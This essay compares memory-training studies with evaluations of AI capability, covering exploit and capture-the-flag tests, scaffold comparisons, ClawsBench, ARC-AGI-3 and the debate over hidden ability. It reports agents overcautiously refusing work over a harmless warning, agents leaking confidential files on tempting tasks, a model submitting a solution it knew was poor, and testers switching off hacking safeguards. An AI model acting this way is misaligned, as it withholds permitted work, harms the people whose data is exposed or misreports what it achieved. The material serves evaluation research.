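Li and colleagues count the loci group's gain as transfer because it was statistically significant and the untrained group's was not. That does not show that the two gains differ, and the gap between them is about a fifth of a digit. Twenty days of practice with places and images clearly did not improve digit recall as much as SF's hundreds of hours with running times did. The other untrained task asked people to detect changes in the positions of objects. At its hardest level, the n-back group became 78 milliseconds faster, the loci group 35 and the untrained group 18. Only the n-back group's improvement was significant.

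Even for words, the loci group's advantage depended on the test. Li and colleagues scored word memory by how well people could tell the right items from others. Everyone improved on concrete words, and the loci group's gain was not reliably larger than the rest. On abstract words, only the loci group improved significantly. The scoring suggests a recognition test, which would fit De Beni and Cornoldi's finding that the method adds little when people don't have to recall the words themselves.

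Zheng, Boogaart and colleagues (2025), in *Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills in humans elicit changes*, looked for changes in both the brain and behaviour. They randomly assigned young adults to train their memory for words, practise finding their way around a virtual city, or watch educational videos. Seventy-five people completed the ten two-hour sessions. The word group used a variant of the method of loci based on time instead of places. By the end they could recall much longer lists, but the benefit for new material was modest. They learned an untrained list of 12 words faster than before, while the other groups did not, but the researchers devised the measure for this comparison after the fact. Of the three measures they had registered in advance, only one showed some sign of a benefit specific to word training.

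Brain scans showed no growth in the hippocampus or cortex after either kind of training, and no change in the major bundles of nerve fibres. The way brain areas worked together during a memory task did change, mostly in networks involved in control. Dresler's team had also found changed connections between brain regions in their loci group, whose resting brain activity had become more like the athletes'.

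This conflicts with Ondřej's summary that training in the method changes the brain's structure as well as its function. The two sources disagree only about structure, where Ondřej relies mainly on two Norwegian studies, one of adults aged 42 to 76 and one of adults in their seventies. Older brains may respond differently, perhaps because training slows a decline that has not yet begun in students. The time-based method may also make different demands from a route. The safest reading is that healthy young adults can become much better at memorising words without any measurable growth in the brain.

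Zheng and colleagues also found that people with a larger hippocampus gained more from the word training. If this correlation, found in only 26 people, holds up, it would be a reason for caution about studies that compare experts with everyone else, since a larger hippocampus could have helped the experts become experts.

### Testing the limits in younger and older adults

In the 1980s, Paul Baltes, Reinhold Kliegl and Jacqui Smith in Berlin used the method of loci to study ageing. They suspected that an ordinary memory test says little about how much a person could improve, and they distinguished three levels of ability:

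- **Baseline performance** is what a person achieves on a standard test without any help.
- **Baseline reserve** is the further improvement the person can make at once under better conditions, such as more time or clearer instructions.
- **Developmental reserve** is the additional improvement that becomes possible through training.

Someone who recalls more words when given 20 seconds per word instead of five is using baseline reserve. If the same person learns the method of loci and practises it for weeks, the further gain comes from developmental reserve. The researchers called their approach "testing the limits" because they trained people for a long time and then made the task harder until performance fell.

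In their main experiment, they taught the method to 18 students with an average age of 24 and 19 older adults with an average age of 72, using a route of 30 locations that the researchers had chosen. They then varied the time allowed for each word. Both groups improved greatly. Ondřej has converted the results into standard deviations:

| Seconds per word | Gain, younger adults | Gain, older adults | Younger adults' lead after training |
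|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.60 | 2.05 | 1.71 |
| 15 | 4.05 | 1.91 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 3.19 | 1.73 | 2.51 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.62 | 1.04 |

The gains can't be compared as numbers of words, because a standard deviation may represent more words in one group than in the other. The training helped everyone, but the younger adults gained more at every speed, which widened the difference between the groups. Across all speeds, the younger adults finished 2.79 standard deviations ahead. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, an average older adult would score below more than 99% of the younger ones.

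Baltes and Kliegl (1992) tested whether the older adults only needed longer to learn. They brought back 35 of the 37 participants and continued until each had completed 38 sessions in all. The older adults still did not catch up. Baltes and Kliegl concluded that ageing reduces developmental reserve itself, probably for biological reasons.

Untrained scores are therefore a poor basis for predicting how two groups would compare after training. Adding the same amount to everyone's score would not reliably correct for the lack of training, because the group that starts ahead may also gain more. In other cases training could narrow or reverse the gap, and nobody can tell from untrained scores alone which will happen. The gap after training also depends on how fast the words are presented in the final test. At one second per word, the younger adults led by only 1.04 standard deviations, probably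 because neither group had time to form many images. At five seconds per word, the lead was more than twice as large, apparently because the younger adults could use the method at that speed while many of the older ones struggled to keep up.

Experience explains some of the difference between individuals. Lindenberger and colleagues trained older graphic designers, who had worked with images throughout their careers. The designers outperformed other older adults by about one to two standard deviations, depending on the presentation speed, but still fell well short of young adults. Each group had only six people, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

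A study by Verhaeghen and Marcoen suggests that part of the widening comes from people who do not use the method properly. They taught it to 76 older adults and 63 students. With the most time to study the list, the students gained 1.62 standard deviations and the older adults only 0.90. Among those who used the method correctly, the students gained 1.66 and the older adults 1.77, although the older adults still finished well behind. With the least study time, the older adults gained less even among correct users, at 0.51 against 1.26 for the students. People who use a technique correctly may well have been more able to begin with, so these figures can't fully separate ability from technique. They do suggest that speed limited the older adults more than an inability to learn the method did.

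Many people who learn the method of loci stop using it outside the laboratory. According to *Fostering Self-Management of Everyday Memory in Older Adults*, only 25% of the older adults who learned memory techniques in ACTIVE, a large American training trial, later recalled words in a pattern that suggested they were using the method. The method is designed for this kind of test, so even fewer probably used it for shopping lists or appointments. Anschutz and colleagues followed up with nine older adults three years after teaching them the method. Most remembered something about it and thought it valuable, but only one still used it consistently.

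## Hacking tests repeated with better tools

A model can take the same test twice without changing, unlike a person who trains their memory. In 2024, security researchers at Google gave GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, a set of hacking exercises on which it had previously scored about 5%. With tools and several attempts, it scored 100%. The models in the 2024 experiments are long out of date, so their scores don't show what AI can do in 2026. But the experiments are still the clearest case of a dangerous-capability evaluation that gave a low score because the model lacked aids.

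### Meta's test

The exercises came from Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which was designed to track whether language models could exploit flaws in software. The researchers randomly generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a flaw, and asked the model for an input that would trigger it. Because the programs were new, no model could have memorised the answers. The researchers also had a working solution to each exercise, so they knew that all of them could be solved.

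The easier of two sets of exercises involved buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. A model earned half a point for overwriting that memory and a full point for putting the right value there. The harder set covered a wider range of memory errors, and the model scored only if it made the program fail.

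Most models scored zero on the buffer overflows. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", but they expected scores to rise as models became better at coding.

### What Naptime changed

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero team, which hunts for unknown security flaws, objected that Meta had made the exercises unrealistically difficult. They repeated both sets with their own scaffold. (They named it Naptime because it might let them nap while it did their jobs.) The two set-ups differed in almost every respect:

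| | Meta's set-up | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The reply could contain only the answer | The model could reason at length |
| Steps | One reply | Up to 16 per attempt |
| Tools | None | A code browser, a debugger and a way to run short Python programs |
| Feedback | None | The model could run the program, see what happened and correct itself |
| Attempts | The average of several | The best of up to 20, chosen by an automatic check |

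Some of these aids help a model the way pen and paper help a student. For example, one step in the exercises is to convert a whole number into binary, which a model may get wrong without tools but can do exactly by running a short program.

Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt themselves, which gives a baseline for the same model on the same tasks. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo, where 1.00 is perfect:

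| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Harder set | Harder set, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same, with better crash detection | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

(On the harder set, the scores for 20 attempts with Meta's prompt include the better crash detection.)

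With only extra attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 on the buffer overflow exercises, all of it from half points, because it never fully solved an exercise in 20 tries at each. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 in a single attempt, so most of the gain came from the tools, the feedback and the room to reason. Glazunov and Brand did not report a run with room to reason but no tools, so we don't know how much each contributed.

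The gain on the harder set was smaller than the announcement suggested. Project Zero announced a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but 0.24 was the previous top score, and GPT-4 Turbo's own was 0.16. Better crash detection alone doubled its score to 0.32 without helping the model, presumably because the original test had missed some of its successes. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs had an unintended and much easier way to crash. After they removed it, the score for 20 attempts was 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime. That gain of 23 percentage points is the fairest measure of what the scaffold added on this set, and it is less than half the announced gain.

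Weaker models gained much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored 0.19 on the buffer overflows in 20 attempts without tools and 0.21 with them. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model must make several tool requests in a row without a mistake, which the smaller models could not do reliably. Even a capable model sometimes did slightly worse with the scaffold. On a single attempt at the corrected harder set, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 0.27 to 0.22.

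The aids also reversed the order of the models. Without tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on the buffer overflows and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.02. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better because its answers varied more and so more often fell in the range that earned half a point. With Naptime, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.99. An evaluator who relied on the unaided ranking would have worried about the wrong model. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, training widened the lead that younger adults already had.

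The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Neither Meta's prompt nor Glazunov and Brand's first version said that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 in 20 attempts, which suggests the earlier prompt had understated its ability.

### A simple agent on InterCode-CTF

Specialists spent about a year on Naptime, but a second case from 2024 suggests that the aids missing from a test can be ordinary.

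In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into a deliberately flawed program or system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In *Language Agents as Hackers*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues turned 100 tasks from a high-school contest into a test called InterCode-CTF. They gave GPT-4 a command line and ten turns per task, and it solved 40 tasks. They concluded that language agents could not do multi-step security tasks "out-of-the-box", and noted that GPT-4 tended to repeat a failed command with small changes.

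In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues repeated the test for the research group Palisade and solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%). Besides GPT-4's score, the earlier results they cite are 24 of 81 tasks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and 72 of 100 for EnIGMA, an agent with specially designed interactive tools.

Those figures are not directly comparable because the teams used different models and different sets of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks, mostly because the tasks needed internet resources that were no longer available. If the EnIGMA team solved none of those 15, their 72 successes are 85% of the remaining tasks, and Palisade's lead shrinks from 23 percentage points to ten.

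A better comparison keeps the model fixed. With the original agent, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, solved 26 of Palisade's 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. With the improved agent, it solved 79 in five attempts. (The full 81 required a second model, o1-preview, to write the plan.) Turtayev and colleagues made changes that any competent programmer could have made:

- The agent kept the full history of its commands and their results. The original showed it only the last five, each cut to 500 characters.
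- It had up to 30 turns. With ten, agents often found the flag and ran out of turns before they could submit it.
- It wrote down its reasoning before each command and made a plan partway through.
- Its replies followed a fixed format, so the software could read them correctly.
- Common security programs were already on the machine.

Several of these repair what METR calls spurious failures.

When Turtayev and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from the finished agent, none proved essential. The agent solved 81 tasks with all of them, 73 without the fixed format, 77 when limited to ten turns, and 78 without the plan or without the extra programs. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o, it solved 71. A more complex design that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better than the simple one. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag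 Competitions* (2026), which covers a wider set of benchmarks, similarly found a larger gap between a model alone and a model with agent software than between successive generations of models. This holds only for models good enough to use the software, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's results with Naptime show.

The 95% score probably overstates the agent's ability a little. The contest's tasks were public, and the agent sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other tasks, which suggests that the models had seen some of the answers in training. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those may have been easy. The best agent still solved at least 72 of the other 76 tasks. Memorised answers also don't easily explain why GPT-4o improved so much, because it would have memorised the same answers when it solved 26. Another weakness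 is that the team refined the agent on the same tasks they used for the reported score, whereas METR advises evaluators to take the final score from a separate set.

### What the scores could support

Meta's low scores showed only that models could not solve these exercises in a single reply with no reasoning, no tools and no chance to test an answer. Within two months, Project Zero showed that the ability was present. However, Naptime covered only two of Meta's types of exercise, and nobody in these studies gave the models aids for the others, such as the database attacks on which GPT-4 Turbo had scored 20%.

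Yet Meta's practical conclusion may well have been right for the models of the time. Even after seeing a perfect score, Glazunov and Brand thought AI needed substantial progress before it could meaningfully affect the daily work of security researchers. The exercises always contain a flaw, and the model always reaches it in the same way, whereas much of a researcher's real work is deciding where to look in a large system and working out what an attacker could control. InterCode-CTF is also far from real hacking, since its creators needed an average of three and a half minutes per task.

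Bhatt and colleagues at Meta chose their exercises on the principle that a model which solved them reliably would have made "a significant breakthrough" in exploiting flaws. With Naptime's tools, GPT-4 Turbo then solved every buffer overflow exercise, but the Naptime team described the achievement as "rather basic". A developer who relied on the unaided score would have underestimated the model, but would probably have overestimated it by applying Meta's principle to the aided score.

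Better evidence of practical ability came in November 2024. Willison (2024) describes how Project Zero used a successor to Naptime, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, to find a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached a release. With Meta's prompt and one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 0.01 on the buffer overflows, and no one would have predicted the SQLite find from that score. Still, one flaw found by a system that leading experts built and ran does not show what a criminal could have done with the model.

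These two cases don't show how large the gap usually is. Both teams repeated tests with low published scores, which left plenty of room to improve, and Project Zero chose Meta's test because its design looked wrong to them.

### Where these tests stand in 2026

By 2026, the more common problem with hacking tests was that they had become too easy for the best models. In April, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so capable at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by an independent research group, attributes part of this confusion to tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Some testers had also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

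Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF, into one index. Most of them measure exploitation (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Much of the difference came from newer and harder tests. The jump in exploitation therefore looks real, but its size is uncertain.

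The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, which led to much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. The count of flaws doesn't show how much the model and the spending each contributed, because both changed together, whereas Project Zero had changed the aids and kept the same model.

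Other evidence is mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. But the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the improvement is probably more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

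UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, warns that its simple scaffold and low token budget understate what models can do. The institute keeps these limits so that it can compare models over time. Even with them, Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt. Each task would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more.

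The exercises have also moved closer to what Glazunov and Brand found missing in 2024. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary user of the public versions would not get the same results simply by asking.

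## The same model run with different surrounding software

The hacking re-tests changed the tools, the feedback, the number of attempts and the scaffold at once. In 2026, several teams kept the model and the tasks fixed and changed mainly the scaffold. At one extreme, the change made no detectable difference; at the other, it raised the share of tasks solved from almost zero to more than half. The largest differences appeared when one set-up left out something the model needed, such as instructions for a tool or its own earlier reasoning. When both set-ups were adequate, the difference was usually small, though it could be larger on harder tasks or when one scaffold suited the model much better than the other.

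Scaffolds vary widely in design. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies 13 open-source coding agents, describes designs ranging from a loop that retries until the software passes its tests to a search through many possible fixes.

### Three scaffolds on one task

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds that divide up the work differently. Suppose a spreadsheet lists last year's visitors to twelve museums, and the question is in what year the busiest one opened to the public. The simplest scaffold, ReAct (short for "reason and act"), might go like this:

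1. The scaffold gives the model the question and a list of tools.
2. The model asks to run a short program that opens the spreadsheet. The scaffold runs it and adds the result to the conversation.
3. The model picks out the busiest museum and looks up its history. A web page gives 1898 as the year of its founding.
4. The model submits 1898, and the loop ends.

The answer is wrong because the museum did not open to the public until 1904. The model might have checked this on its own, but the scaffold didn't include an instruction to do so.

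The planner-actor-rater scaffold runs the same model in three roles, each with its own instructions:

1. The planner, which has no tools, writes a short list of steps.
2. The actor carries them out with the tools and submits 1898.
3. The rater compares the answer with the question and replies that more work is needed, because 1898 is the founding year.
4. The planner revises the list, the actor finds 1904, and the rater accepts it.

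In the third scaffold, the model first writes a detailed plan without using any tools. The scaffold then starts a fresh prompt containing the plan, and the model follows it with the tools. If the plan doesn't make clear that the model should look for the opening year and not the founding year, the model can end up with 1898, because the scaffold never returns to the planning stage.

### A 28-point difference on GAIA

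GAIA tests general assistants on questions that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace gave five models 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each question under each scaffold. The models were Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (from weakest to strongest), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Starace registered the predictions and the main analyses before collecting the data.

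These are the scores on the harder questions, leaving out attempts that a software error cut short. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst scaffold if those attempts count as failures:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan first | Gap | Gap with errors as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
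| Opus 4.7 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The main result is a 28-point spread for Opus, from 0.56 to 0.84, but its size depends heavily on how one treats the errors. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that the company's own published software could not read. This spoiled 314 attempts, all in the two scaffolds with a planner. Opus's gap is 14 points if every spoiled attempt would have failed anyway, and 28 if they would have succeeded as often as the rest. The true figure is probably in between, because the error occurred after the software had removed earlier web results from a long conversation, and long conversations are more likely on hard questions.

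The scaffolds also had different tools. Starace had planned to give all three the same ones, but ReAct kept those of the standard version it came from, which had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Opus's scores with the two scaffolds that shared a set of tools differ by only one point. Its large gain over ReAct with those two may therefore come from planning, better search or both. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about nine for planner-actor-rater and six for planning first. This difference may also come from the tools, because a browser may need more calls than a search tool to find the same fact.

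Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, although the registered plan had it on. A model that reasons at length before acting may already do much of a separate planner's work, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the Anthropic models fit the prediction once the spoiled attempts are left out, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Opus may have had little room to improve on the easier questions, where it already scored 0.83 with ReAct, or a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. Starace's data can't separate the two explanations, and the unequal tools make both harder to judge. Across companies, however, GPT-5.5 had the highest ReAct score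 on the harder questions and the smallest gap.

The prediction still failed where it mattered most. An evaluator can't assume a new model is strong enough that the scaffold makes little difference. Testing even one alternative scaffold, as Starace recommends, would show whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold.

### Coding agents with similar scores

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex, their software for coding agents. If better scaffolds bring out much more ability, evaluators who use simpler ones should get scores that are too low. METR tested this in February 2026 by comparing the two products with its own scaffolds.

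METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. It ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with ReAct and with Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5 with Codex and with Triframe. In Triframe, METR's more elaborate design, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

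METR recalculated the results many times on random samples of its data to see how much chance could affect them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%, but Triframe's lead was not statistically significant.

The commercial products may have done no better because they are designed for a person who checks in from time to time, and METR's tasks have no such person. In METR's transcripts, GPT-5 with Codex often finished by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

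To check whether the products had run short of tokens, METR quadrupled Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the preliminary result. The commercial scaffolds could still have a moderate advantage, because METR considers its adaptations of both products somewhat rough and did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may be much better at using Codex. METR's earlier checks on other models had not found a major improvement either.

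Vats and Golev found similarly small differences in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rates with different scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. Only the largest difference, which amounts to just four tasks, was clearly more than chance.

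Some combinations, however, used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same with both models. With Goose, the failures came mostly from bad reasoning. With OpenHands, the agent tended to fail at checking its work or run out of turns, and with OpenCode it sat in idle loops until time ran out. A scaffold that wastes tokens may score as well as others when the token budget is large but fall behind when it is small.

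Newer surrounding software does not reliably improve a model's results. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one unchanged model with 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code. They used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source programs. The success rate did not improve significantly from the first release to the last, while token use nearly doubled.

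The releases' scores ranged from 23% to 39% and averaged 30.5%, according to *Don't Blame the LLM*, a blog post about the study. The correlation between release order and score was slightly positive (0.208), but chance could easily produce one that size (p = 0.231). Chance probably also explains some of the 16-point range, because each task is worth two points. Even so, two evaluators who installed different releases could have reported quite different scores for the same model.

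Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that releases with many new features tended to score higher but use more tokens. Drops in score were most often associated with changes to how the software manages context or communicates with the model. The releases whose drops they traced had all passed the project's automatic checks, which test whether the code works, not whether the agent still solves problems. Users who notice a drop usually blame the model.

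### When the agent lacks instructions

METR compared scaffolds that already gave the model what it needed, as did Vats and Golev. ClawsBench, a test of office work, produced much larger differences by leaving out some of what the model needed.

For *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitation versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, which agents operated by typing commands. One task was to read a rota in a document, check the calendar for holidays, look through a discussion about swaps and post an updated rota. Six models attempted the tasks using an agent program called OpenClaw, with and without two aids. The first was a set of files explaining the commands for each service, which the agent could open when needed. The second was a page of ten rules, such as handling every item on a list and ignoring orders hidden in documents.

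Without the aids, the models completed 0% to 8% of the ordinary tasks. With both, they completed 39% to 63%:

| Model | Without aids | With both aids |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 58% |
| GLM-5 | 3% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 63% |

The lower-scoring agents "without scaffolding" still had OpenClaw to run the loop and carry out commands, so they mainly lacked guidance.

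Li and colleagues call the low scores an "information floor" because they think the models could do office work but did not know how to operate these particular services. The agents without instruction files made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands, and 39% to 65% of the runs without either aid ended within three steps. As further evidence, the companies' own agent software, which has some tool definitions built in, partly made up for the missing aids. GPT-5.4's score without the aids rose from 1% to 30% in Codex, and Opus 4.6's rose from 0% to 17% in Claude Code. Once the agents had both aids, switching between OpenClaw and the companies' software changed the scores by no more than six points.

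One result fits this reading less well. For the stronger models that Li and colleagues tested with each aid separately, either aid alone raised the success rate from near zero to about 55% or 60%. The page of rules was meant to guide how the agents behaved across the services, not to document every command. So some agents may have been able to work out the commands but stopped too soon. In both cases, the low score was a poor measure of what the model could do.

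The aids raised scores, but the size of the gain is less certain because Li and colleagues refined the aids on the same tasks they used for scoring. They call the improvement an upper bound on the gain to expect on new tasks until someone tests the aids on a separate set.

The aids also exposed harmful behaviour. ClawsBench includes tasks that tempt an agent to do damage, for example by sending confidential files to outsiders. In OpenClaw, the models took a harmful action in 0% to 4% of attempts without the aids and 7% to 23% with them. Most of the agents without aids looked safe because they could do very little.

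A scaffold can also leave out information that a plain prompt would include. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a task in which a model has to write a missing piece of code. The plain version shows the model the contents of the file, while the agent version requires the model to open the file itself. With a limit of ten steps, the models did worse as agents. A model fine-tuned for agent work needed a limit of 75 steps to match the plain version, with a score of about 64%.

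### Keeping or discarding the model's reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, runs some models with two kinds of software, which differ mainly in what they carry over from one move to the next.

In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. In the adapted set-up, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises older material when the conversation grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapted one.

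Those two figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. At a low setting, they were 17.5% and 98.0%. Writing good notes evidently took a lot of reasoning, whereas a model that kept its earlier thoughts needed very little extra. On the games that both set-ups solved, the adapted one also used 49% fewer tokens.

The gap persisted in the next model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's explanation that this score came from the adapted set-up and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard one.

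OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI blamed the score on the software, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the model together with its set-up. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires the same set-up for every company, without settings made for one provider.

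Both arguments are reasonable, but they support different uses of the score. The standard set-up is better for ranking models from several companies. The adapted set-up is more relevant to what a user can do with a model, because users can switch on the same features. It is also arguably closer to the human test, because the people who played the games had no notepad but could remember why they had made their last move.

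The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, but the first figure matches the standard set-up and the second the adapted one. On the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for models released less than two months apart. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI had used the 99.95% figure to declare the start of the age of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize said it was not making that claim.

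### A fit between model and software

The best scaffold may depend on the model. The clearest evidence comes from the part of Starace's experiment where the scaffolds had the same tools. On the harder questions, Haiku scored 0.51 with planner-actor-rater and 0.25 with planning first, while Gemini scored 0.75 with planner-actor-rater and 0.86 with planning first. The software error did not affect Gemini, and Haiku's difference is still 20 points if the spoiled attempts count as failures. Perhaps a weak model writes poor plans and needs a rater to catch the mistakes, but Starace did not test that explanation.

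METR's preliminary results also suggest that which software works better depends on the model, since Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Training may be one cause, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that companies reportedly optimise some models for particular agent software.

The same model can respond differently to a single line of text depending on the software around it. In ClawsBench, the imitation services displayed a warning that authentication was disabled. When GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw, it treated the warning as a reason to stop and refused 39 runs across 21 tasks. In Codex, it received the same warning and continued.

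Averages can hide such effects. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal, which measure safe behaviour rather than ability. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold lowered the average score across all models by less than one percentage point. A third scaffold, which split each question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because most of the copies did not receive the multiple-choice options. On the flattery test, however, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

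### The dispute over hidden ability

If a change of software can reveal so much, today's models may have other abilities that nobody has yet brought out. People who work on AI safety call such hidden abilities an overhang.

An early attempt to measure such gains came from Davidson and colleagues in 2023. They wanted to compare improvements from prompts, tools, scaffolds and other techniques that developers can add after training. Their common unit was the compute-equivalent gain:

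compute-equivalent gain = training compute an unaided model would need to reach the aided score ÷ training compute actually used

Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model without the scaffold would need five times as much training compute to reach 55%. The gain is then fivefold. Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results and found that most gains were more than fivefold and some more than twentyfold, similar to the range UK AISI cites. Where a technique required fine-tuning, it typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

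These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since trained their models much more heavily to reason and use tools. Compute-equivalent gain also works badly as a unit when a model fails because it lacks information. More training compute would not necessarily teach a model the commands of an office system it had never seen, so the compute-equivalent gain from an instruction file could be impossible to calculate.

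People who believe the overhang is large point out that users learned most of what they could do with GPT-3 only after it appeared in 2020. Companies now move on to the next model before anyone has studied the current one thoroughly. A policy that requires a developer to stop at some level of ability may therefore take effect too late.

Sceptics reply that the easy gains have mostly gone. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and this brings out much of the ability that clever prompts and scaffolds used to reveal. They also argue that waiting for a better model has gained more than working on scaffolds. METR has put real effort into its scaffolds, including two to three weeks of engineers' time on two models, according to Starace, but the sceptics think six months of the companies' own training raised scores more. They ask for examples of useful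 tasks that current models fail but could complete with a better general-purpose scaffold. Believers in the overhang answer that failing to name an example today is weak evidence against it, since people will know far more about using these models in three years.

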